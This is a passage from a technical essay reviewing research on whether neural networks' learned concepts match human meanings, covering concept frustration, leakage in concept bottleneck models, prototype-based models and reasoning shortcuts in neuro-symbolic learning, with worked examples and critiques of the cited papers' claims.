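In the chess study, a new concept adds to what a player already knows. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept frustration* that a missing concept can also disrupt the relations among the concepts people already have, and that the disruption can reveal a gap in their vocabulary.

They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. A traveller at the equator is about 10,000 kilometres from each pole, and going halfway to the North Pole would leave them 5,000 kilometres from it and 15,000 from the South Pole. If the traveller could instead descend halfway to the Earth's centre, both poles would be 5,000 kilometres away, measured along the smaller sphere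 at that depth. Someone without the concept of depth can't make sense of both distances shrinking at once.

To look for such cases in a network, Parisini and colleagues take the known concepts from a bottleneck model and possible missing ones from a sparse autoencoder. Each is a direction in the same space of activations. They compare two directions *u* and *v* with

*s*(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀ*Fv* / √(*u*ᵀ*Fu* × *v*ᵀ*Fv*),

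which runs from −1 to 1. The matrix *F* gives more weight to differences that affect the answer. It comes from a separate classifier trained without concepts, and is an average of *p*(1 − *p*)*gg*ᵀ over inputs about which that classifier is unsure, where *p* is its predicted probability and *g* is the direction in which its score rises fastest.

A third direction, *c*, frustrates two known concepts, *a* and *b*, if the product *s*(*a*, *c*) × *s*(*b*, *c*) differs in sign from *s*(*a*, *b*). The size of the product is the strength of the frustration. In an invented example, the two distances have a similarity of −0.6 to each other, and their similarities to depth are −0.7 and −0.5. The product is +0.35, which differs in sign from −0.6, so the frustration is 0.35. If several directions frustrate the same pair, the largest value counts.

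Parisini and colleagues call this a "contradiction", which is too strong. Three quantities can all be negatively related to one another, as the distances and depth are on a real planet. It is wrong to expect two quantities to rise and fall together just because both fall as a third rises.

They simulated the flat and round worlds 50 times each, and the measure was reliably higher in the round one (*p* = 0.005). An ordinary similarity measure that ignored the task did not differ reliably between them (*p* = 0.12). In 600 synthetic datasets, bottleneck models were less accurate when hidden concepts opposed the relations among known concepts than when they reinforced those relations. The classifier without concepts did about equally well in both cases, so the task itself hadn't become harder.

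The measure also rose in these datasets when the hidden concepts opposed the known ones, but the reason is unclear. If a classifier's score is just a weighted sum of the activations, *g* points the same way for every input. Every similarity is then exactly 1 or −1, the signs always agree, and frustration is zero. Parisini and colleagues generated the synthetic data so that the best possible classifier depends only on a weighted sum. A perfectly trained classifier would show no frustration, however the concepts were related, so the differences they measured must come from imperfections in the trained classifiers.

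The researchers also tried two real tasks. One was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and intensity of sentiment as the missing one. The other was to tell gulls from terns in photographs, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the missing one. In both tasks, frustration between the two known concepts fell when the bottleneck model also learned the third. But the evidence is weak, because the *p*-value was 0.0488 in each task and came from ten rounds of training in which any two rounds shared eight-ninths of their training data. The researchers had also left out concepts that people already had names for, so the tests don't show that the method can find a concept nobody knows.

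### Can a new word be misunderstood too?

After Kim's talk, an audience member asked how to keep people from replacing a new term's meaning with a simpler one, as happens with *p*-values. People often treat a small *p*-value as confirming their hypothesis, though it can only count against the null hypothesis. Kim replied, "I don't have an answer", and said that researchers should study people's reasoning as closely as they study machines.

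Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim partly answer this with their argument about bias. They argue that a new label leads people to assume that the thing is different and unknown, so they don't wrongly assume that they already understand it. Writing *sentiment*ₘ instead of "sentiment" shows readers that they have a meaning to learn, which they would otherwise have no reason to ask about. They don't claim that naming a concept is the same as understanding it, and they expect new words to help most with concepts just beyond what a person already understands.

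I find the reply convincing only for a reader's first encounter with a word.

"*P*-value" was a new term with no everyday meaning, and people still misunderstood it. Readers also have to learn a new word from descriptions or examples. Descriptions use old words, which can mislead, as "lack" does. Examples can fit more than one meaning, so a word taught with cherries could mean "red" or "round". The chess study at least tested its pupils on positions they hadn't seen. Researchers could do the same for *sentiment*ₘ by asking people to predict the unit's value for new texts, including sarcastic ones.

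Another audience member pointed out that the machine concepts people never learn might include some that matter for safety. Kim agreed that *M* and *H* will never coincide, and said that even two Koreans in a room disagree. She thinks people have time to learn only part of *M*, and that some of it may be beyond human intelligence, so researchers will have to choose which concepts are worth learning.

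## Whether human labels give a model's concepts their human meaning

The builders of concept bottleneck models hope to spare users most of the effort of learning a machine's concepts. They collect pictures that people have labelled, for example, "red" or "not red", and train one of the network's variables to reproduce the labels. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) grant in *GlanceNets* that this looks perfectly sensible statistically, since with enough unbiased labels and a large enough network, the learned concept should match the human one.

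The usual check is concept accuracy, which Koh and colleagues define as how accurately the network's first stage predicts each concept. As in the red sports car example, this check fails when two properties always occur together. Even in a collection with cars of every colour and shape, a variable can match all its labels and still carry information that its name doesn't cover.

### What a correct label can hide

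Bottleneck models usually give each concept a number between 0 and 1, and concept accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 the number falls. In the invented example below, a network has one variable for "red" and one for "blue", and both match the human labels for every car.

| Car | "red" | "blue" | "red" + 0.6 × "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red sports car | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| red family car | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
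| blue sports car | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| blue family car | 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 |

The last column is a weighted sum of two colours, yet it separates sports cars from family cars perfectly. Suppose the second stage outputs "positive" whenever the sum is above 0.8. It will then explain that the red sports car is positive because it is red, and the blue one mostly because it is blue. A reader could not tell from these explanations that the network is sorting cars by shape.

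*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of concept leakage in which a model raised its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its variable for "young". Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make the final answers worse and often improves them.

The risk depends partly on the training method, and Koh and colleagues compare three. In joint training, both stages learn together, so the concept variables also change in whatever way improves the final answer. In sequential training, the first stage learns from the concept labels alone, and the second stage then learns from the first stage's outputs. This removes the pressure to store extra information, but the second stage can still use any that is there. In independent training, the second stage learns from the human labels and receives the first stage's outputs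 only after training, so it never learns to use the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, although that difference may still exist.

### Digits and sprites

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, gave one of the first demonstrations that a variable trained on human labels can carry information beyond its label. They trained one variable for the handwritten digit 4 and another for 5, using fully labelled pictures of only those two digits. They then used the two variables to sort pictures of the other eight digits into even and odd. If the variables had represented only 4 and 5, accuracy should have been close to chance, but it was significantly higher.

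The experiment shows that the variables carry extra information, but not necessarily that their meaning differs from the human one. A person who rated how much each digit looked like a 4 might well rate a 9 higher than a 2, and those ratings could also help tell odd digits from even ones.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt, 2021) applied methods for explaining trained networks to bottleneck models and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Such methods can mislead, as saliency maps did in the caption experiment. Mahinpei's test is more direct evidence because it measures what someone can predict from the variables and doesn't depend on interpreting a picture.

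Marconato and colleagues repeated the digit test and added one with dSprites, a set of small pictures, each of a white shape on a black background. They trained networks with complete labels for shape, size and rotation, using only pictures with the shape near the centre. Then they moved the shapes around and tried to predict, from the concept variables alone, whether a shape was within a certain distance of one corner. The answer depends only on position, which none of the variables should represent.

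They measured leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. They tested their proposed model, a GlanceNet, with and without its step for rejecting unfamiliar pictures.

| Test | Ordinary bottleneck | GlanceNet without rejection | GlanceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| even or odd digit | about 28% | about 30% | about 2% |
| shape near the corner | 80% | 98% | negligible |

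A leakage of 28 per cent corresponds to an accuracy of 64 per cent, and a leakage of 80 per cent to an accuracy of 90 per cent. So the ordinary bottleneck's values for shape, size and rotation could be used to predict, with 90 per cent accuracy, whether the shape was near the corner. Unlike a person's concept of a square, the model's evidently changed when the square moved.

More labels of the same kind wouldn't have helped. The *GlanceNets* paper attributes this to a statistical dependence between the concepts in the training pictures and those left out. A digit that is a 4 can't be an 8, so a variable that represents "4" more accurately also carries more information about the other digits. This explanation fits the digits but not the sprites, where the leakage was much larger even though shape has nothing to do with position. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, by the same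 three researchers, offers a better explanation for the sprites. Training had kept "shape" separate from position only near the centre. No training picture constrained how the variable would behave near the edge, and more labels for centred squares wouldn't have changed that.

### Refusing to answer

A GlanceNet has an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from them. Some of the numbers are named concepts, trained on human labels, and the network uses only these to produce its answer. The others hold whatever else the decoder needs to rebuild the picture, such as details that nobody has a name for, so the network doesn't have to store that information in the concepts.

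During training, the network learns a typical point, or prototype, for each class in the space of concept values. The network rejects a new picture if its concept values lie too far from every prototype or if the decoder rebuilds it badly. Marconato and colleagues set the limits so that about 95 per cent of the training pictures would pass.

When a GlanceNet rejected a picture in the leakage tests, the researchers entered a random answer for it. This accounts for most of the improvement, because the GlanceNet rejected about 85 per cent of the unfamiliar digits and random answers don't leak. If the remaining 15 per cent leaked at the 30 per cent rate found without rejection, overall leakage would be about 4.5 per cent (0.15 × 30). The reported figure was about 2 per cent.

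So the concept variables still contained the information, but the network didn't use them. This is a reasonable safeguard, since a person may also refuse to apply a word to something very unfamiliar. But anyone who knows what a square is can easily recognize one near the edge of a picture.

In a separate experiment on familiar pictures, Marconato and colleagues measured how closely a network's named variables matched the labelled factors by testing how well a linear rule could recover each factor from only a few variables. GlanceNets scored higher than ordinary bottlenecks in 13 of 15 comparisons, across three collections of pictures and with labels on between 1 and 100 per cent of the training examples. Yet without rejection they leaked at least as much as the ordinary bottleneck in both leakage tests, so a good alignment score on one range of pictures is evidently weak evidence of alignment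 on another.

### A definition, and what zero leakage means

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* defines leakage more generally. The researcher picks a label *Y* that depends only on factors the concepts should exclude, such as position, and sets those factors independently of everything else. Leakage is then the advantage that the concept variables give to the best possible predictor:

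*Λ* = max E[log *q*(*Y* | concepts)] − max E[log *r*(*Y*)]

The predictor *q* uses the concepts, while *r* guesses without them. Each term is the average logarithm of the probability that a predictor gives to the correct answer. If half the shapes are near the corner, *r* does best by giving each answer a probability of ½, which scores −1 bit. A predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time and always 90 per cent confident scores about −0.47, so the concepts leak 0.53 bits. The ordinary bottleneck's 64 per cent accuracy on the digits means only that at least about 0.06 bits leak.

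Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage lies between two amounts of mutual information:

*I*(concepts; *Y*) ≤ *Λ* ≤ *I*(excluded factors; *Y*)

The upper bound holds because a picture can reveal the label only through position, so the concepts can't reveal more about the label than position does. The lower bound holds because one can always build a predictor that uses all the information in the concepts. If the network gives each picture a fixed set of concept values, the lower bound is exact.

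They also prove that aligned concepts don't leak. An aligned "shape" variable depends only on shape and independent noise, so moving the shape never changes the variable, and it can't help predict a label that depends on position. Likewise, if only one of several named concepts bears on the label and people can vary the concepts independently, the aligned variables for the others don't leak.

Both the preprint and the published version go on to claim that zero leakage means the concepts contain no information about the excluded factors. This is wrong. The claim rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that information can't increase along a chain of steps. The concepts are connected to the label only through the excluded factors, so the inequality gives

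*I*(concepts; *Y*) ≤ *I*(concepts; excluded factors),

and the paper has it the other way round. Suppose the label is "left half of the picture" and the "size" variable rises whenever a shape moves up. If horizontal and vertical positions are independent, the variable says nothing about the label, and leakage is zero. But the variable still encodes vertical position, and a test with the label "top half" would reveal it.

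The proof that aligned concepts don't leak still holds, because it doesn't depend on the converse, that concepts which don't leak are aligned. But zero leakage for one label shows only that a variable lacks the information that this label requires. A researcher could show that "size" contains nothing about position only if leakage were zero for every label that someone could construct from position.

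A variable that leaks nothing about other properties may still not be aligned. Two examples are the folded variable, |redness − 0.5|, and a variable that always equals 7.

### Are continuous values to blame?

Leakage also occurs on familiar pictures. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) starts from the finding that a second stage trained on the network's concept probabilities predicts labels better than one trained on the true concepts. But leakage also corrupts the concept predictions and makes human corrections less effective. One cause the paper identifies is an insufficient set of concepts.

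Marconato and colleagues take an example from this work in which a model has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "tail" and "fur". Both animals have both, so these concepts don't help, and training can improve the answers only by storing other information in the concept variables. The variables can hold this information because they can take any value between 0 and 1. On this account, leakage arises when a continuous variable represents a yes-or-no concept.

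Marconato and colleagues reply that the real cause is a lack of alignment. If the "fur" variable depended only on fur, it would carry no information about whatever distinguishes cats from dogs, even if it could take a million values. This is correct, but it comes close to restating the problem, because "leaking" and "misaligned" both mean here that a variable responds to something other than what it is named for. Havasi and colleagues explain more about why training produces such variables, and their diagnosis suggests rounding the values to 0 or 1 as a remedy.

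Rounding would prevent all leakage if the concepts were always correct, because the rounded variable would then be identical to the human label. But mistakes can also leak information about the answer. For example, suppose half of 100 cats and half of 100 dogs have long fur, and a rounded "long fur" variable is correct except that it marks 20 short-haired cats as long-haired. Its concept accuracy is 90 per cent. It marks 70 cats and 50 dogs as long-haired, so someone who guesses "cat" for those animals and "dog" for the rest will be right 60 per cent of the time. With 11 variables that each point to the right animal 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 75 per cent of the time.

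Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, report that Monte-Carlo dropout can produce graded concept values without leaked information. This technique runs a network many times, each time with some randomly chosen units switched off, and combines the results. Their finding suggests that a scale from 0 to 1 makes leakage possible but not inevitable, which fits the reply better than the original diagnosis.

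*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses two terms from information theory. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Training on human labels pushes a variable towards sufficiency, and concept accuracy tests for it, but neither has much to do with minimality. The paper proposes adding minimality to the training objective, so that the concept's true value should be enough to predict the variable. The "red" variable in the first table would fail this requirement, because knowing that a car is red isn't enough to predict whether the variable's value is 0.9 or 0.7.

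### Measuring leakage in ordinary data

The definition of leakage requires someone to set the excluded factors independently, which is easy with drawn shapes but hard with photographs. In ordinary data, even a perfect concept carries information about other properties. In the collection where 90 of the 100 cars are red sports cars or blue family cars, a car's true colour carries 0.53 bits of information about its shape. An aligned "red" variable therefore carries the same 0.53 bits, and counting them as leakage would be unfair.

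Recent measures of leakage subtract the information that the true concept carries. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses the term "task leakage" when a predicted concept carries more information about the final answer than the true concept does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the average excess, and also the excess information that pairs of predicted concepts carry about each other. It compares four kinds of model, each trained once on automatically discovered concepts.

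| Model | Excess information about the answer | Excess information between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a list of numbers. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that such models may be less interpretable than ordinary ones because the lists have more room for extra information. The results in the table are consistent with this, but each model was trained only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

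The model with the lowest scores, the ECBM, also has the least informative explanations. *Measuring What Matters* points out that an ECBM computes its answer from the image, not from its concepts. Nothing in training therefore pushes extra information into the concepts, but the concepts don't explain the answer either. Other models send part of the image directly to the second stage through a side channel that bypasses the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* also counts this as leakage, which seems right from the reader's point of view. In both cases, the network relies on something that the named concepts don't describe.

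*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* proposes a measure based on prediction. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, from weakest to strongest. It then adds concepts in that order and compares how well their learned and true values predict the answer. If the learned values of the least relevant concepts predict the answer well when the true values don't, the learned values must contain extra information. The score averages these gaps, ignoring any where the learned values do worse.

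All such measures depend on the predictor used to detect the information, since a weak one may miss what a stronger one would find. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested an information-based measure on synthetic data with controlled leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability varied with the choice of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. They leave tests on real datasets to future work.

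A low score also doesn't mean that the name is right. In the original collection of cars, a "red" variable that responds only to shape carries exactly as much information about everything as the true concept does, so its excess is zero. Comparing predicted values with true ones can show that a variable has additional meaning, but not that its meaning has been replaced by another that always coincides with the right one in the data.

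### Labels from other models

To avoid the cost of human labels, many researchers now get concept labels from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data. For example, a vision-language model can label each x-ray as showing a bone spur or not, and the bottleneck model is then trained on those labels. Colamonaco and colleagues don't consider the need for concept labels a significant limitation, because vision-language models can supply them.

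When a foundation model supplies the labels, there is a second place where the meaning can change. Suppose the foundation model agrees with a doctor about bone spurs on 90 per cent of the x-rays, and the bottleneck reproduces 95 per cent of the foundation model's labels. A researcher who has only those labels will report a concept accuracy of 95 per cent. The bottleneck's agreement with the doctor could be anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent, depending on whether its mistakes add to the foundation model's or correct them. If the foundation model consistently mistakes a harmless shadow for a bone spur, neither the accuracy nor the leakage score will show it, because researchers calculate both as if the model's labels were correct.

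*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* mentions two further problems with labels from language models or online sources. The labels may leave out a concept that the reader needs, and a single label may mix several meanings or points of view. Such labels therefore can't guarantee that a model's concepts match those of any particular person. Labels from a crowd of strangers can't guarantee this either, and in fields like medicine the crowd may lack the expertise to provide them.

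Marconato and colleagues suggest training the model first on general labels that are easy to collect, then adjusting it with a few labels from the intended reader. This saves effort only if the general labels already contain most of the information in the reader's concepts. They also suggest asking the reader to label only the least aligned concepts. Finding those concepts requires estimating alignment without a full set of the reader's labels, a problem they leave open.

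### Showing what a concept looks like

Colamonaco and colleagues designed prototype-grounded concept models so that people can see what the network classifies as red and correct it, rather than trying to guarantee that training gives "red" the right meaning.

The model first splits an image into parts, such as the separate objects in a scene. It compares each part with a fixed number of learned prototypes, which here are small pictures, and picks the most similar one. Each prototype has a list of concepts, which the model assigns to the part. If the closest prototype shows a small cyan metal sphere, the model records "small", "cyan", "metal" and "sphere". It then rounds the concept values to yes or no and computes the answer from them.

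People can therefore see a concept's meaning as a list of pictures. "Red" applies to an image if some part of it looks like one of the prototypes marked "red". Colamonaco and colleagues call the full list of prototypes and their concepts a concept alignment table. To stop a prototype from carrying information that its picture doesn't show, the model recalculates the prototype's internal code from the picture. Halfway through training, it also replaces each prototype with the closest real image part, so that people don't have to interpret blurry, artificial pictures.

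The restriction to a limited set of prototypes costs little accuracy. The figures below are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

| Pictures | Concepts: ordinary bottleneck | Concepts: prototypes | Answers: ordinary bottleneck | Answers: prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coloured digits | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| celebrity faces | 81.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| birds | 89.9 | 90.0 | 63.6 | 63.4 |

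On the faces, two rival models with side channels got only about 77 per cent of the concepts right but still answered slightly more accurately than the ordinary bottleneck, as one would expect if their answers relied partly on the side channels.

To test whether people could repair a misunderstanding, Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on digits with deliberately wrong labels. It learned some false rows, such as a picture of a 1 with the concept "5". Removing these rows raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures from 92.9 to 96.9 per cent. Correcting their concepts instead raised it from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent. In an ordinary bottleneck, the same mistakes would be spread through the network's weights, so nobody could fix them by editing a row in a table. The experiment measures the benefit of fixing bad rows but gives little evidence of how often a reader would spot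 them. A subtly wrong example of a bone spur might be harder to notice than a 1 labelled "5". A longer table also gives the reader more to check, although it improves accuracy.

The separation into parts also offers some protection against the problem Raman and colleagues found, where a concept such as tail colour depended on the bird's head or body. If a part contains only the tail, the head can't influence the result. But Colamonaco and colleagues treated each bird photograph as a single part, so this protection was missing for the kind of image in which the problem had been found.

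The table also doesn't show how the model compares a new picture with the prototypes. It shows which pictures the model uses as examples of "red", but a neural network decides what resembles them. If every prototype marked "red" is a red sports car, a new car could resemble them in colour or in shape, which is the same ambiguity as in the saliency map. Several varied prototypes would reduce this ambiguity, and Colamonaco and colleagues infer from theirs that hairstyle doesn't matter for "brown hair". To check "red", a reader can give the model a red family car and a blue sports car and see which one it matches to the prototypes.

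## Whether concepts can get the right meaning without labels

Labelling every concept in a picture is slow, but the final answer is often already available. For example, a recording of a drive shows when the driver stopped, even if nobody has marked the pedestrians and traffic lights. Some researchers therefore train concepts using only final answers and a rule that people write in advance, such as "a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The network learns to detect both concepts in whatever way makes the rule give the right answer. Systems that combine a network with written rules are called neuro-symbolic.

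A correct rule doesn't ensure that a network learns correct concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that a network could mistake every pedestrian for a red light and still stop whenever it should. Its explanation would then mention a red light on a road that has no traffic lights. They call it a reasoning shortcut when a network reaches correct answers through concepts that have the wrong meaning.

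### Two tasks with more than one solution

Suppose we train a network on pairs of handwritten digits and give it only the sum of each pair. It reads each digit separately, in the same way, and adds the two readings. Every training pair is either 0 and 2 or 1 and 1, so the sum is always 2.

The network has to read 1 as 1, because two equal readings must add up to 2. Its readings of 0 and 2 only have to add up to 2, which leaves three possibilities.

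| How the network reads 0, 1 and 2 | Sum for 0 and 2 | Sum for 1 and 1 | Sum for 0 and 1 (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

More pictures of the same pairs wouldn't distinguish the three networks, since all three get every one right. Pictures of a 0 and a 1, labeled with the correct sum, would rule out the second and third networks.

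In other tasks, even complete training data allows several solutions. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two properties, A and B, is present. A network could report each property as present when it is absent, and vice versa, and still get the right answer for all four combinations.

Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts in this task. If the network predicts A and B together from the whole picture, it can output any combination that gives the right answer. Two combinations give "yes" and two give "no", so the network has two choices for each of the four true combinations. Of the resulting 2⁴ = 16 ways of always being right, 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to predict each property from its own part of the picture, the inversion is the only shortcut left. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives a similar example with sums, in which a network outputs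 8 and 2 for every pair of digits that adds up to 10 and never learns to recognize digits.

### Which mistakes renaming can repair

The network that reads 0 as 2 and 2 as 0 still tells all three digits apart. Someone with a few labelled digits could notice the swap and correct the readings, but they would have to do so before the addition. Changing only the words in the explanation would leave the sum as it was, giving 0 + 1 = 3. Renaming can't fix the network that reads every digit as 1, because its readings don't distinguish the digits.

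The 15 shortcuts in the task with A and B divide in the same way. One swaps A and B, one inverts both, and one does both, so under each of these three, every true combination still gets a different report. Two labelled pictures, one showing A alone and one showing neither property, are enough to tell these three apart from each other and from the correct reading. The other 12 give the same report for at least two different combinations. For example, a network could always report A as absent and report B as present exactly when the answer is "yes", so its variable for B would record only the answer.

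Marconato and colleagues warn that naming a network's concepts after training works only if the network has found the true concepts, though their order may differ and their values may be changed one-to-one. They think a network is unlikely to find these concepts by chance.

The difference would matter if someone reused the driving network. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting it in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road. If the network has simply swapped the two concepts, an engineer who notices can swap them back before applying the new rule. But if its "red light" variable responds to both and its "pedestrian" variable to neither, the engineer can't tell from them which one was there.

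### A definition of intended semantics

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, define success in a way that allows for repairable differences. Let *g* be the true concepts in a picture and *α* the function that turns them into the concepts the model reports, *c*. The model applies a rule *β* to these, while the correct rule for the true concepts is *β*\*. The model has the intended semantics if

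*α*(*g*) = *ψ*(*P*(*g*)) and *β*(*c*) = *β*\*(*P*⁻¹(*ψ*⁻¹(*c*))).

Here *P* changes the order of the concepts, and *ψ* changes the values of each concept separately and one to one. The second equation requires the model's rule to undo both changes and then apply the correct rule. A model that reports every 4 as 8 and every 8 as 4 can therefore qualify, as long as its rule treats a reported 8 as a 4.

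So a model can have the intended semantics even when its concepts have the wrong names. The network that inverts A and B has the intended semantics, because inverting both inputs doesn't change the answer to "exactly one of A and B". But the later overview requires the concepts to have their true values, so it counts the same network as taking a reasoning shortcut. The overview's standard is the relevant one for someone reading an explanation, unless somebody has already corrected the names.

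Concept bottleneck models usually learn their rules too, which allows more kinds of mistake. Bortolotti and colleagues define a joint reasoning shortcut as a model that fits the training data perfectly but lacks the intended semantics. The fault can lie in the concepts, the rule or both. In the task with A and B, 16 models fit perfectly when the rule is fixed, and four of these have the intended semantics. If the model can also learn any rule that gives "yes" or "no" for each reported combination, the number of perfect models rises to 168, and only eight have the intended semantics. (Some of the 168 differ only in what their rules would do with combinations that the network never reports.)

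In Bortolotti and colleagues' main example, a model has to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A model can turn every even digit into 0 and every odd digit into 1, then subtract the second result from the first. This gives 0 for the first two kinds of pair and 1 for the third, which is correct if 1 means "odd". But an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, which isn't a valid answer.

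### When final answers are enough

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that final answers can fix both the concepts and the rule under the following conditions:

- Each picture determines its true concepts, and these determine the answer.
- The model's concepts have the same possible values as the true ones.
- Hesitating between two sets of concepts that lead to different answers never makes the model more confident in an answer than settling on one of them would.
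- There are no joint shortcuts among models that always report definite concepts.

Every model that fits the data perfectly then has the intended semantics. The last condition already assumes there are no definite shortcuts, so the theorem's contribution is to rule out models that spread probability over several concepts.

The last condition can be hard to check. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, even when the rule is known. Finding one shortcut is enough to show that a task is unsafe, but nobody knows an efficient general way to show that there are none. The paper also shows that it is not enough to test swaps of two values. Even if every swap produces a wrong answer somewhere, a longer cycle, such as reading 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and 2 as 0, may produce no wrong answers.

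Some tasks are easy to check for shortcuts. Adding two digits has none if every pair appears in training and the network reads each digit in the same way. Two 7s add up to 14, and two equal readings can add up to 14 only if each is 7. Knowing only whether the sum is odd or even doesn't show how the network reads a digit in this way, because any digit added to itself gives an even number.

The overview reports a related theorem by Wang and colleagues for networks that make some mistakes. For pairs of digits, the error rate on the digits is at most a constant times the square root of the error rate on the sums, as long as the network gets few sums wrong. Making 100 times fewer mistakes on the sums therefore lowers the bound for the digits only tenfold.

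### What models learned in practice

Bortolotti and colleagues tested models on both digit tasks, adding two digits and saying whether their sum is odd. They also used a version of Clevr, a collection of pictures of simple objects. In this version, a logical formula sorts scenes of two to four objects into three classes. None of the models in the table below had concept labels. DeepProbLog was given the correct rule, and the others had to learn theirs.

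The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's reports that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The researchers matched the model's concepts to the true ones as well as they could before scoring, so a low score reflects errors that renaming the concepts would not fix. Collapse measures how much a model merges different concepts, and is 0 when it merges none.

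| Model | Sum: answers | Sum: concepts | Odd or even: answers | Odd or even: concepts | Odd or even: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| bottleneck without concept labels | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| the same with probabilistic logic | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
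| ensemble of the probabilistic version | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Most models learned to read digits well from the sums alone, as the theory predicts for a task without shortcuts. On the odd-or-even task, they answered well but learned poor concepts, and even DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule, scored only 0.43. We would expect a collapse of 0.80 from a model that uses only two of the ten digit values (1 − 2/10), which is all the task requires. The self-explaining network hardly merged any digits but still scored only 0.49, so avoiding collapse isn't enough to learn good concepts.

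The learned rules were no better than guessing on this task. On Clevr, the three models tested scored 0.99 for answers but between 0.19 and 0.25 for concepts.

### Which remedies helped

In another experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues trained the bottleneck model without any pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. They also tried adding concept labels, or training the rule directly on true concepts and answers.

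| Extra training | Answers on familiar kinds of pair | Answers on the missing kind |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Only the model with both kinds of help did well on the missing pairs. But when the researchers gave its learned rule the true concepts, the rule scored only 0.69 on those pairs.

They also tried three remedies that don't need labels. One trains the model to rebuild the picture from its concepts, and another encourages it to use all the concept values. The third, contrastive learning, trains it to give similar reports for altered copies of a picture and different reports for different pictures. On the odd-or-even task, concept labels improved every measure. Contrastive learning reduced collapse, but none of the three remedies improved the concepts or the rule, even in combination.

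The options are somewhat better when the rule is fixed. Marconato and colleagues report that a few labelled examples of each concept can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if the network's concepts form clearly separate clusters. In the published tests they summarise, both approaches removed all shortcuts in the arithmetic tasks and in two collections of simple shapes, but neither did in a collection of real driving scenes. Nobody has tested most of the other remedies on that collection.

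A second question about the same pictures can also rule out some shortcuts. In the example with 0, 1 and 2, the network might have to give the product of the two digits as well as their sum. The network that reads every digit as 1 would then fail, since 0 × 2 is 0 and it would answer 1. The network that swaps 0 and 2 would still get both answers right.

Marconato and colleagues overlook such exchanges in a similar example with the pairs 4 and 5, and 3 and 2. They claim only the correct reading gives both the right sums and products, but exchanging 4 and 5 does too. The extra question removes the errors that renaming can't repair, and someone with a few labels can then correct the exchange. In the example with 0, 1 and 2, asking whether the first digit is smaller than the second would have ruled out both shortcuts, as long as the 0 comes first.

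When shortcuts remain, comparing several networks can reveal which concepts to distrust. If a task has no shortcuts, all networks that fit it perfectly must agree on the concepts. A method called bears trains an ensemble of networks to give correct answers through concepts that differ as much as possible. In the driving task, the networks might disagree about pedestrians and red lights but agree about green lights. According to the overview, five to ten networks are enough in practice. But agreement doesn't prove that a concept is right, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

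### Learning from pictures alone

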